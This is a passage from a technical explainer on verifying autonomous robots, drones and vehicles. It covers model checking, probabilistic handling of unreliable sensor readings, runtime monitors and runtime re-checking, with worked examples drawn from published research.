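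| Merging equivalent states | Details that the labels don't mention | Generating the full model is already too slow |
| Compositional proof | Full automation, since someone must find the promises | The property depends on close interaction |
| Abstraction with refinement | A definite answer until refinement is complete | The property depends on most of the detail |
| Bounded search | Everything beyond the bound | Errors need long executions |
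| vGOAL's quick error search | Proof that there are no errors | Faults need several robots and repeated deliveries |
| Statistical model checking | Certainty, and coverage of all policies | Failures are rare or choices remain open |

Engineers have to give up exhaustive checking when the reduced model still does not fit in the available memory, or when a check takes longer than they can wait after each change to the rules.

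A smaller model is the best substitute if the missing detail cannot affect the property, or if leaving it out can only add behaviour. The engineer can also prove a narrower claim. For example, Hinrichs and colleagues proved that a mutual exclusion protocol, which should prevent two programs from using the same resource at once, works for any number of programs as long as no more than two compete at a time. A monitor then has to count the competitors and look for violations when there are three or more.

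Sampling is suitable if the robot's policy is fixed, each run has a clear end, and the acceptable failure probability is not too small. If none of N runs fails, plain sampling can confirm a failure probability limit of about 3/N, but no lower. An engineer who can do at most 100,000 runs can therefore confirm a limit of 0.00003, but not 0.000001.

Runtime checks are necessary when the model cannot contain the relevant facts, such as when a component is a black box or its supplier may replace it. They can prevent harm only if a monitor can detect the danger while a safe action is still available. If a failure is rare, the choices are open and no safe action remains by the time the danger can be detected, neither sampling nor monitoring can replace the proof. The designer then has to simplify the system until an exhaustive check is possible, for example by reducing the number of robots that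 share an area.

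## How are live and unreliable sensor readings handled?

A sensor delivers numbers or images, which software turns into the facts that a robot's decision rules use, such as "the path is clear". A static model is built before any reading exists, so it has to allow for mistakes in this conversion. A monitor has the actual readings, but they may be wrong, late or missing.

### From a reading to a decision

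Suppose A1 is approaching a warehouse crossing, and its distance sensor measures 3.4 metres to the nearest object ahead. In Yang and Holvoet's 2022 design, the processing module turns this reading into a logical fact. If the designer has set the limit at 3 metres, that fact is "A1's path is clear". A rule then allows A1 to drive on, and the decision component checks that the next state meets the safety requirements.

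The rule has no access to the distance itself, so it treats 3.1 metres and 30 metres alike. With three possible facts ("near", "medium" and "far"), A1 could slow down before it has to stop. But the static model would then have to cover 3³ = 27 combinations for three robots, instead of 2³ = 8.

The monitor uses the same facts as the rules. If the sensor misses a person, the module reports a clear path and A1 drives on. The requirement "A1 drives on only if its path is clear" still holds in the trace, because the monitor checks only what the module reports. The monitor can detect the mistake only with information from another source, such as a camera above the crossing.

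Readings are also out of date by the time A1 acts on them. Suppose sensor data arrive every half second and a decision takes up to 0.8 seconds. At 2 m/s, A1 can travel 1 metre before the component uses a reading and another 1.6 metres before the decision takes effect, and it then needs 2 metres to stop. The limit for a clear path should therefore be at least 4.6 metres, so an object at 3.4 metres is too close. The module can also time-stamp each fact and change it to "unknown" if no new reading arrives within, say, one second. The rules can then treat "unknown" as "blocked".

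### Allowing for readings in advance

A static model can treat a sensor as an unrestricted input, as the larger version of the cruise control model did. For the crossing, the engineer would record "a person is there" and "the sensor reports a person" as separate facts and allow any combination of the two. If she then proves that A1 never drives on while the sensor reports a person, the proof also covers broken sensors. But she cannot prove that A1 never drives into a person, because the model allows the sensor to report a clear path forever, even when a person is there.

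She could add the assumption that the sensor never misses a person more than twice in a row. If A1 waits for three clear readings in a row, the model checker can prove that it never drives on when a person has been standing there during all three. The proof no longer applies if the sensor misses a person three times in a row.

Alternatively, she can use probabilities. If the sensor misses a person in 5% of readings and its errors are independent, it misses the person three times in a row with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The model checker can use this figure to calculate the probability of a collision.

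### How much one alarm says

During operation, the monitor can combine each reading with what it already knows. Suppose a person is in A1's way at 1% of crossings. The detector raises an alarm in 95% of readings when a person is there, and in 5% when nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after one alarm is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059,

or about 16%. Out of 10,000 crossings, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those cause an alarm, but so do 495 of the 9,900 safe ones.

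A second, independent alarm raises the probability of danger to about 78%, since about 90 dangerous crossings and 25 safe ones produce two alarms. If the first reading gives no alarm, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.05%.

These figures depend heavily on how common danger is. At a busier crossing where a person is in the way 5% of the time, a single alarm from the same detector means a 50% chance of danger.

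### Choosing when to stop

A monitor that estimates a probability needs a threshold for stopping the robot. After two readings, the estimate is 78% if both were alarms, 1% if only one was, and 0.003% if both were silent. With a threshold of 0.5%, A1 therefore stops if either reading was an alarm, while with a threshold of 10% it stops only if both were. The table compares these two rules with taking only one reading and stopping if it is an alarm.

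| Rule | Missed, out of 100 dangerous crossings | Needless stops, out of 9,900 safe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, stop if either is an alarm | 0.25 | 965 |
| One reading, stop if it is an alarm | 5 | 495 |
| Two readings, stop only if both are alarms | 9.75 | 25 |

The probability of danger above which A1 should stop depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless stop. If it is C times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + C). For C = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so A1 should stop if either reading is an alarm. For C = 20, it is 4.8%, so A1 should stop only if both readings are alarms.

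These figures assume that the two readings make independent errors. Suppose instead that in half of all cases the second reading simply repeats the first, for instance because the same reflection is still on the floor. Two alarms then mean a 26% chance of danger instead of 78%. The rule that waits for two alarms causes 260 needless stops instead of 25, and the rule that stops after either one misses 2.6 dangers instead of 0.25. If the second reading always repeats the first, a second alarm leaves the estimate at 16%.

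Correlated errors affect the static calculation too. If the sensor's view is blocked during all three readings, they count as one reading, and the probability of missing the person is 5%, or 400 times the earlier figure. To represent this, the model needs an extra fact that persists from one reading to the next, such as "the sensor's view is blocked". A different type of sensor, or a reading from another position, is less likely to repeat the error.

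### Tracking a state that nobody can see

The calculation so far also assumes that the person stays where they are. A **hidden Markov model** (HMM) drops this assumption. It is a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot see, and each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The monitor keeps a probability for every state, which together form its **belief**. Updating the belief after each observation is called filtering. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′, and O(s′, z) the probability of observing z in s′, the new probability is

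b′(s′) = O(s′, z) × Σₛ b(s) P(s, s′) / N,

where Σₛ adds up the terms for all old states, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a person on the crossing is still there at the next reading with probability 0.8, and an empty crossing becomes occupied with probability 0.002. In the long run, the crossing is then occupied about 1% of the time. After the first alarm, the probability of danger is 16%. By the time of the next reading it has fallen to

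0.161 × 0.8 + 0.839 × 0.002,

or about 13%, because the person may have left. A second alarm raises it to 74%, and silence lowers it to 0.8%.

If the next reading is lost, the monitor can do only the first half of the update, so its estimate is 13%. After ten lost readings the estimate is 2.6%, and it gradually returns to 1%. Software that treats a lost reading as silence would instead lower the estimate to 0.8% immediately, even though no new data arrived.

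Gaps also affect requirements about order. If the log loses the event "A1 picks up a workpiece", a monitor will wrongly report that A1 dropped something it never picked up. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes runtime verification with state estimation, in which a hidden Markov model (HMM) predicts which events may have occurred during a gap and passes these predictions to the automaton that checks the requirement. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), the result is a probability that the execution satisfies the requirement. The method was originally meant to save computing time by observing only part of an execution, but filtering often added more than ten times as much overhead as monitoring the events themselves, so the saving is doubtful.

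The HMM may have been learned from incomplete logs. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) shows that ignoring missing observations can cause extremely large errors in the learned model. Engineers should therefore record where the gaps are, for instance by numbering the messages.

### When the hidden system also makes choices

A pedestrian at a crossing may wait or walk, and an engineer may have no sound basis for assigning a probability to either choice. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) models this case as a Markov decision process whose states the monitor cannot observe directly. Each state has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. Given the observations so far, the monitor calculates the highest average risk that any way of making the choices could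 produce.

One of their examples is an aircraft that is about to land while a vehicle moves near the runway. The vehicle can be on the right, in the middle or on the left, and the middle is the dangerous position. Under one particular choice, it starts on the right and then either stays there or moves to the middle, with equal probability. The sensor reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still on the right. After this report, the vehicle is in the middle with probability

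(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 9/13,

or 69%. Other choices would have led to other beliefs, and the monitor has to keep track of them all.

The number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Junges and colleagues construct models with a starting state and n pairs of states, where each pair has a "low" and a "high" state. The system is in each pair with probability 1/n, and a separate choice for each pair determines whether it is in the low or the high state. This gives 2ⁿ beliefs, or 8 for a model with 7 states and more than a million for one with 41 states.

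A monitor can discard any belief that is a mixture of others, because one of the unmixed beliefs always has the highest risk. In these models, though, none of the 2ⁿ beliefs is a mixture, so the monitor can't discard any of them this way. Rounding small probabilities down to zero isn't safe. If only a state whose probability was rounded to zero could have produced the next observation, the monitor would classify that observation as impossible.

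Their alternative, called unrolling, avoids storing beliefs. The monitor makes a copy of the model for each observation received so far, so that every state also records its step. A path that contradicts the recorded observation at any step returns to the start. A path that matches all the observations ends in one of two final states, "crash" or "no crash". Its probability of ending in "crash" is the risk of the last state it reached before that, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model checker then calculates the maximum probability of reaching "crash".

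The returns to the start have the same effect as discarding every path that contradicts the observations. With the single alarm from the earlier example, and "danger" in place of "crash", the probability x of ending in "danger" satisfies

x = 0.0095 + 0.941x.

The first term is the probability of a danger with an alarm, and 0.941 is the probability of no alarm, which sends the path back to the start. The solution is 0.0095/0.059, the same 16% as before. This method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace, but its memory use grows with every observation.

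Junges and colleagues tested filtering and unrolling on 50 random traces for each of several models, allowing one second per observation. The filtering method discarded mixtures, and the unrolling method used an exact solver. The table shows how many traces each method followed for 500 observations without running out of time.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
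| Landing aircraft, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Landing aircraft, two-state sensor, more detail | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another that it sees only nearby | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to monitor. Filtering handled the largest model easily but almost always failed on the smallest, where many different states fit the same observations. It also failed whenever the aircraft's sensor could switch at random between two internal states. Such a sensor can represent persistent errors, so filtering may not work if correlated errors are modeled more realistically. A faster, iterative solver followed all 50 traces for the more detailed aircraft model but only 35 for the smallest model, because unlikely observations made its calculations difficult.

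The test traces came from simulations of the same models, so the results show how fast the methods are, but not how accurate the risk estimates would be for a real aircraft or robot.

### Putting a neural network into a static model

Many robots use a neural network to interpret camera images. These networks are usually too large for a model checker to analyse, and nobody can list all the images a camera might produce. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each possible network output for each true state. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts the network's correct and incorrect outputs on a set of labelled images. The table and models of the controller and the robot's motion together form a Markov chain that PRISM can check.

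The table can hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. It classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Its errors in the dark also had a pattern. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network reported one wrong heading 621 times and the correct state only 499 times.

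Watson and colleagues built a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The aircraft started on the line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9. The worst-case probability of straying was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table based on all the images gave 30.7%, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. That table redraws the lighting at random at every step, so a bad reading in the dark can be followed immediately by a good one in bright light.

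They also give a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that, from any permitted distribution of starting states, each period, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε, and that an error-free period leaves the aircraft's states in a permitted distribution. The probability of an error within k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of bright and dark periods. For ε = 1% and ten periods, this bound is about 9.6%.

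A worst-case version of the table contains ranges instead of exact probabilities, which makes the model an interval Markov decision process. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied this to a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. Their method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins, calculates a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin, and then widens the interval to allow for changes within the bin. In their simulated detector, the detection probability falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, so a single bin covering that range would average about 50%, which overestimates detection at 40 metres.

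Choosing a bin size is the same kind of decision as choosing "near", "medium" and "far" for A1. Small bins describe the detector more precisely but contain less data. If 1,000 readings fill 10 bins equally and the detector succeeds half the time, the 95% interval for a bin runs from about 40% to 60%. With 100 bins, it runs from 19% to 81%. For a car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the range that Cleaveland and colleagues calculated contained the true safety probability at every bin width they tried. Without the extra widening, the range contained the true probability only when the bins were very small.

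### When conditions differ from the calibration data

Detection rates may not hold outside the conditions in which engineers measured them. Suppose dust reduced the crossing detector's success rate from 95% to 60% and raised its false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The chance of danger when the detector reports nothing would then be 0.5%. A monitor still using the old rates would report 0.05%, understating the danger by a factor of almost ten.

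In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured how such a change affects a static guarantee. A simulated vehicle had to come close to a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier behind the target. The vehicle's own position was known, but its estimates of the target's position contained random errors. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates in each, and used these estimates to build an interval Markov decision process.

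The data give 95% confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. If they do, the vehicle is guaranteed to succeed with at least the probability that the model checker calculates. The calculated probability can depend strongly on the size of the tiles. In a small test, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half as wide, because the coarser model included many movements that the vehicle could not make.

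Peper and colleagues tested how a vehicle performed when conditions differed from those in its original model. The model checker had put the probability of success between 58% and 100%. When conditions stayed the same, the vehicle succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a constant error to the vehicle's estimates of the target's position. With an error of 2.45 units, it succeeded in 50.5% of runs, below the guaranteed minimum of 58%. With 2.7 units it succeeded in 17.6%, and with 3 units in only 2.5%. These results did not invalidate the proof, which applied only to the original model.

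They also calculated, from new data, how likely it was that the ranges still described the vehicle's estimates. The median across all tiles was between 65% and 78% under the original conditions and zero in all ten changed ones. They left out errors between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not say conclusively whether the old model still applied, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a smaller change, such as a camera that has slipped slightly out of position. Because the figure is a median, a change that affects only a few tiles, such as those in one badly lit corner, could also leave it almost unchanged.

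## Can a model be checked again while the system is running?

A correct proof can lose its value after the model checker finishes, as happened in tests by Peper and colleagues because the vehicle's position estimates changed. **Runtime model checking** repeats the check during operation, from the current state or with updated probabilities. By then the starting state is known and recent data can replace old estimates, but the check has to finish while the system can still act on the result.

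### Updating the probabilities

Researchers first developed this approach for IT systems that reconfigure themselves. *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems* (Calinescu and Kwiatkowska, 2009) presents a framework that uses PRISM to adapt systems whose components can be modelled as Markov chains. *Self-adaptive software needs quantitative verification at runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes the general method, **runtime quantitative verification**.

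One approach separates the software's specification from the assumptions about its surroundings. Before release, an engineer proves that the two together guarantee the requirements. During operation, a monitor updates the assumptions and a model checker tests whether the requirements still follow. If they don't, the system looks for a different specification that meets the requirements.

Their example is medical software that analyses a patient's data and, if necessary, changes a drug or raises an alarm. Outside suppliers provide these services. One requirement is that a failed alarm follows an analysis with probability at most 0.5%. The analysis fails with probability y = 0.0015, a successful analysis leads to an alarm with probability 0.12, and the alarm fails with probability x = 0.04. The probability of a failed alarm is therefore

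(1 − y) × 0.12 × x,

or 0.48%. If x rises to 0.042, the result is 0.503% and the requirement no longer holds. The software can then switch to another supplier's alarm service, after checking that the new combination meets all the requirements.

Patients can also request an alarm. If that alarm fails, the monitor raises its estimate of x, and the model checker may find that the requirement about analyses no longer holds. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation because the failed alarm did not follow an analysis.

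The monitor can update its estimates by Bayesian learning, which combines earlier estimates with new observations. Suppose the docking robot's original probabilities are weighted as if they came from 1,000 attempts, with 20 crashes, 900 successes and 80 retries. In the next 1,000 attempts, the robot crashes 40 times, succeeds 900 times and retries 60 times. Adding the counts and dividing by 2,000 raises the crash probability from 0.02 to 0.03 and leaves the success probability at 0.90.

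### Solving the model in advance

Running a model checker after every update may take too much time or memory for a small computer. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) proposed doing most of the computation before deployment. The method uses parametric model checking to solve the model once, so the running system only has to insert numbers into a formula.

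For the docking robot, this is the earlier formula for the probability of an eventual crash, here written as c/(c + s), where c is the probability that an attempt ends in a crash and s is the probability that it succeeds. The updated values give 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. The robot's computer needs only one addition and one division to find that the 3% limit no longer holds.

Larger models need matrices. Q contains the probabilities of moving between temporary states, such as "trying", and R contains the probabilities of moving from those states to final ones, such as "docked" and "crashed". The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the probability of ending in each final state. In the docking example, Q is the single number 1 − c − s, the probability of a retry, so (I − Q)⁻¹ is 1/(c + s), the average number of attempts.

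A formula also shows which parameter change affects the result most. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi use this in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* to find the parameters mainly responsible for a violation. At the original docking values, raising c by one percentage point raises the probability of an eventual crash by about one point, while lowering s by one point raises it by only about 0.02 points.

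The estimate can still lag behind the true probability. If the true crash probability per attempt has risen to 0.04, the true probability of an eventual crash is 4.3%, but the estimate passes 3% only after about 640 new attempts and 26 crashes, and is still only 3.2% after 1,000 new attempts. If the old data counted as only 100 attempts, the estimate would pass 3% after about 64 new attempts with three crashes. But a robot whose crash probability is still 0.02 has a 14% chance of crashing at least three times in 64 attempts, so giving the old data less weight also causes more false alarms.

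Filieri and colleagues report that their method outperforms the model checkers PRISM and MRMC when the engineer can anticipate which probabilities will change and these are a small fraction of the total. Markov decision processes are harder because the best choice can change when the probabilities do. With 20 two-way choices, there can be 1,048,576 fixed strategies, each with its own formula.

### When the structure changes

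A formula remains valid only as long as the model keeps the same states and possible steps. Suppose a software update makes the docking robot drive round and line up again after each failed attempt, and 5% of these drives end in a crash. The probability of an eventual crash now satisfies

x = 0.02 + 0.08 × (0.05 + 0.95x),

which gives about 2.6%. The old formula would still give 2.2%, however much docking data the robot collected, because neither c nor s includes crashes on the extra drive. The engineer has to add the drive to the model and derive a new formula.

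A probability that falls to zero can also change the structure. If a broken charger makes every attempt fail harmlessly, c and s are both 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. The correct answer is 0, because the robot retries forever and never crashes.

### Starting from the current state

If no formula is available, the system can run a model checker from its current state. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), an architecture designed for this purpose. A translator turns an agent program written in restricted English into a PRISM model, which is used both before deployment and during operation.

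One example is an unmanned boat that searches for mines. If it has missed part of an area, it can go back at once or at the end of the mission. The agent can start the model from the boat's current state, calculate each plan's probability of success and choose the plan most likely to succeed. Alternatively, it can store the results as beliefs for its other rules to use.

The model had 270,268 states as a Markov decision process. Building it took 38 seconds on a laptop, and checking one query took 1.9 seconds. The query computed the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps, which was 64%. A version without open choices had 157,072 states and took about as long. Because PRISM can reuse a model it has already built, a restart takes only about two seconds. If the model's structure changes, the agent also has to wait 38 seconds for the build.

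A new check isn't always necessary. A model checker can solve the equations for all states together, so an engineer can store the answers to a fixed question in advance. For the larger boat model, storing one 8-byte number per state takes about 2 megabytes. If the answer also depends on how many of the 100 steps remain, the table takes about 216 megabytes. A new check is worthwhile if the question or the probabilities have changed, or if the full state space was too large to explore beforehand.

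Checking takes longer when a system must choose between many alternatives. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of wireless sensor networks that can change their transmission power and routes. A network of 15 devices had 216 possible configurations, and one of 37 devices had 4,096. At one second per check, checking every configuration would take under four minutes for the first network and over an hour for the second.

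Weyns and colleagues trained a neural network to select promising configurations, so that the system analyses only those. In simulations, this had a negligible effect on how well the network met its goals. However, the system is no longer guaranteed to find the best configuration, because the neural network may have rejected it.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

A checker can also search only a limited number of steps ahead. Zhao (2016), in *Online Model Checking Mechanism and Its Applications*, proposed reading the system's state at regular intervals and running a bounded search from each state read. A single bounded search from the initial state can't go past its bound, but repeated searches can reach states arbitrarily deep in the model because each starts from the system's current state. They cover only states near the actual execution, so they don't prove that other executions are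 safe.

A look-ahead search can help even if the system takes several steps before the search finishes. Suppose a search from step 100 covers the next 20 steps and finishes when the system is at step 108. It can still warn of an error at step 115, but an error at step 105 will already have happened. Looking further ahead gives more warning, but each extra step can multiply the work. Three robots with four actions each have 64 joint actions, so there are 262,144 possible sequences of three joint actions and nearly 17 million of four.

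How many steps ahead the checker must look depends on the danger. The robot from the braking example, driving at 2 m/s, needs four half-second steps to stop. Before allowing it one more step at the same speed, the checker must look at least five steps ahead and confirm that the robot can stop. A shorter search may end just before a collision that the robot can no longer avoid.

Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, used a short look-ahead on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. An earlier project had used SPIN to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. Checking took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and communicating with the simulator added about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by building a small model checker, with a fixed model of 15 states, into the robot's program.

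The robot drives straight until its scanner detects an obstacle. The program then uses the scan to label the states of the model. "Safe" means that the robot has enough room, and "horizon" means that it can drive on with no known obstacle ahead. The model checker tries to prove

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)),

which means that no safe path leads to a clear way ahead. If such a path exists, the proof fails and the counterexample is the robot's plan.

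The program looks for short plans first. A two-step plan is a 90-degree turn followed by driving on. If obstacles are close on both sides, the robot turns twice and goes back the way it came, which takes three steps. A four-step plan adds a short drive between two turns.

The researchers compared this planner with a controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. In 45 runs with each method, all starting in a cul-de-sac, the planner's routes were significantly shorter. It had no collisions, while the simpler controller had three. If the two methods were equally safe, there would still be a 12% chance that all three collisions happened with the simpler controller, so the collision counts alone are weak evidence that the planner is safer.

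In two further comparisons, each robot drove around an enclosed area for five minutes. The simpler controller had six collisions in total and spent 89 seconds in the cul-de-sac in one run and 79 in the other. The planner had no collisions, but it once needed three turn-round plans in a row to get away from the cul-de-sac.

Planning took less than 22 milliseconds in every test, against a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The scanner produces only about five scans a second, so waiting for new data can take longer than planning. The method assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot turns accurately enough and that sensor errors stay within known limits. It avoids obstacles but does not steer the robot towards a destination.

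### Predicting a verdict

A monitor with **predictive semantics** considers only the continuations that a model allows, as in the example of the blocked robots, so it can reach a verdict earlier. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) combines such a monitor with a check that the system is still following the model.

The model is written in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language for describing the order in which events may happen. In the first stage, an existing monitor called Varanus compares each new event with this model. If the model does not allow the event, the verdict is "rejected" and there is no prediction.

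If the model allows the event, the second stage examines the possible futures by combining the model with the two automata from the earlier monitor construction. It returns one of the same three verdicts, "true", "false" or "inconclusive". "False" now means that the requirement will fail if the system keeps following the model. "Rejected" means that the system has already departed from the model, so the model can no longer be used to predict what the system will do.

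Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover visits five waypoints and measures the radiation at each. After a green reading it continues, but after an orange or red one it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The table shows when the monitor reached each verdict and when the same outcome became explicit in the trace.

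| Mission | Requirement | Verdict | Event at verdict | Event when explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The mission is completed | True | 25 | 25 |
| No hazard | The rover visits all five waypoints | True | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading, then abort | The mission is completed | False | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading, then abort | Every hazard leads to an abort | True | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading, then abort | The mission is completed | False | 13 | 15 |

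Eight events before the mission ended, the monitor reported that the rover had covered all the waypoints. This early verdict overstates the benefit of prediction, because a monitor without a model could reach it too after the last visit, since no later event can undo the visits. The "false" verdicts are better evidence of the benefit, because the monitor detected the failure two events before the abort with a model, but could not rule out a later completion without one.

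The hazard requirement has the same form as "every request eventually gets a response", which an ordinary monitor can never decide. The model makes a verdict possible by excluding futures in which the rover ignores the hazard. If the rover still ignores it and continues to another waypoint, Varanus rejects the first forbidden event.

Monitoring averaged 1.84 milliseconds per event over 27 runs. The researchers then generated larger, densely connected models to see how this time grows.

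| Model states | Preparation | Varanus check per event | Prediction per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 0.6 ms | 65 ms |
| 200 | 390 to 397 seconds | 1.0 ms | 702 to 757 ms |

The time per event grew with the size of the model but hardly changed with the length of the trace. Doubling the number of states from 100 to 200 multiplied the preparation time by about 16 and the prediction time by about 11. The smallest warehouse model with three robots has 1,799 states. If the times kept growing at this rate, preparation for a model of that size would take about four weeks, and each prediction would take over 20 minutes. These estimates are rough, because the test models had unusually many transitions and the software is a prototype. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a faster predictor could replace the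 present one.

Prediction can therefore make a large state space a problem again while the system is running, which an ordinary monitor avoids. The benefit of prediction depends on how much of the future is already fixed. In another set of tests, one event decided the outcome and a forced sequence of events followed. The monitor reached its verdict 2 events early when the sequence contained one event, and 21 events early when it contained 20.

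### When the answer comes too late

Suppose the rover produced an event every half second and each prediction took 0.7 seconds, as with the 200-state model. The monitor would fall another 0.2 seconds behind with every event. It would finish processing event 17 at 12.4 seconds, only 0.1 seconds before event 25, so the eight-event lead would almost disappear. After a red reading, it would finish processing event 9 at 6.8 seconds, but the abort at event 11 would have happened at 5.5 seconds.

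To prevent harm, an answer must arrive while a safe action is still available, which may be well before the accident. For the robot from the braking example, the distance it drives while waiting for an answer adds to the 2 metres it needs to stop:

| Check | Time | Distance driven while waiting | Free distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan by Chandler and colleagues | 0.022 seconds | 0.04 metres | 2.04 metres |
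| Prediction with 200 states | 0.7 seconds | 1.4 metres | 3.4 metres |
| Query on the LISA boat model | 1.9 seconds | 3.8 metres | 5.8 metres |
| Earlier SPIN planner, with compilation | About 3 seconds | 6 metres | 8 metres |

The times come from different computers and tasks, so they don't rank the methods. They also leave out the age of the sensor data.

The result of a check must also apply to the robot's state when the robot uses it. If a check takes two seconds and starts from the robot's current position, it may produce a plan for a place the robot has already left. The program can instead predict where the robot will be when the check finishes and start from there, with an allowance for error, or it can stop the robot first. In the LISA example, the boat switches to park mode before it plans a route back to the areas it missed, so a two-second check mainly delays the mission.

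## How do static proofs and runtime monitors support each other?

Repeating a full check during operation is often too slow, so an engineer can prove a property once, before deployment, and then monitor only the assumptions the proof depends on.

### What the proof covers

Suppose an engineer has proved that the warehouse robot A1 never hits an obstacle (property P) if the floor has normal grip (assumption A). A monitor reads a moisture sensor under the robot and reports when the trace contradicts A.

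As long as A holds, so does P, but the absence of a report doesn't show that A holds. For example, spilt oil also reduces grip, and a moisture sensor may not detect it.

After a report, the proof guarantees nothing, though A1 may still avoid every obstacle. To keep the guarantee, the engineer must also prove that a fallback controller is safe from every state in which the report can arrive. Because A has just failed, this second proof needs a weaker assumption, for example that a wet floor at worst halves the braking power.

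Detection delay changes the states the fallback has to start from. From 2 m/s, A1 needs 2 metres to stop with normal grip and 4 metres on a wet floor, as calculated earlier. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to report, A1 drives another 0.6 metres before braking, so it needs 4.6 metres free when it reaches the wet patch. With only 4 metres, it would start braking 3.4 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 0.8 m/s. A predictive monitor may give an earlier warning if its calculation is fast enough.

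Since a wet patch may appear anywhere, A1 has to keep 4.6 metres free on dry floors too. Alternatively, it can drive at 1.25 m/s, at which 2 metres are enough even with the delay and the wet floor. Protection against a failed assumption therefore requires more space or a lower speed even while the assumption holds.

### Monitoring a drone's flight

*Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) applies this approach to a drone that patrols a city. About 3,500 lines of high-level code plan the drone's routes and react to events such as a low battery. A model checker runs this code with events in many different orders. It may not reach every state, so its result is weaker than a proof, and Desai and colleagues also call the procedure "systematic testing" for this reason.

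The check replaces the drone's flight with the assumption that, when the software sends the drone to a point, the drone stays inside a tube around the straight line to that point and arrives within a time limit. The route planner chooses only tubes without obstacles, so a drone that satisfies the assumption doesn't hit any.

Desai and colleagues set the tube's width and the time limit by fitting a linear formula to more than 1,000 recorded flights. The permitted drift grows by about 11 centimetres for each metre of distance. A much wider tube would cover more unusual flights, but the planner would reject usable routes through narrow gaps. The formula describes typical flights but does not guarantee an upper limit, so the assumption needs a monitor.

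The monitor uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements over measured quantities in real time. The monitor returns a margin as well as a verdict. If the tube has a radius of 1.5 metres and the drone is 1.4 metres from the line, the margin is 0.1 metres. Desai and colleagues treat a shrinking margin as a warning that the assumption may soon fail.

In 50 flights around a tilted figure of eight, the drone violated the assumption twice. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%. The monitor also detected a flight that came within half a metre of an obstacle.

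Within a few minutes, the model checker also found that the drone could take off with a low battery. The simulations had missed this fault because they always started with a full battery. Desai and colleagues evaluated the system in simulation, using the drone's real flight firmware. They showed that the monitor detects violations, but did not measure how often its warnings come early enough to prevent a collision.

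### One description for the proof and the monitor

In such a design, the engineer may have to write the assumption twice, once for the model checker and once for the monitor. If the two versions differ, the proof's assumption can fail without the monitor reporting it. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* by generating both versions from a single description. Their example is a longer version of the cruise control experiment described earlier.

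They wrote the description as a **trace expression**, which defines the permitted sequences of events. It can put one sequence after another, interleave several, or require a sequence to satisfy two descriptions at once. The method has four steps:

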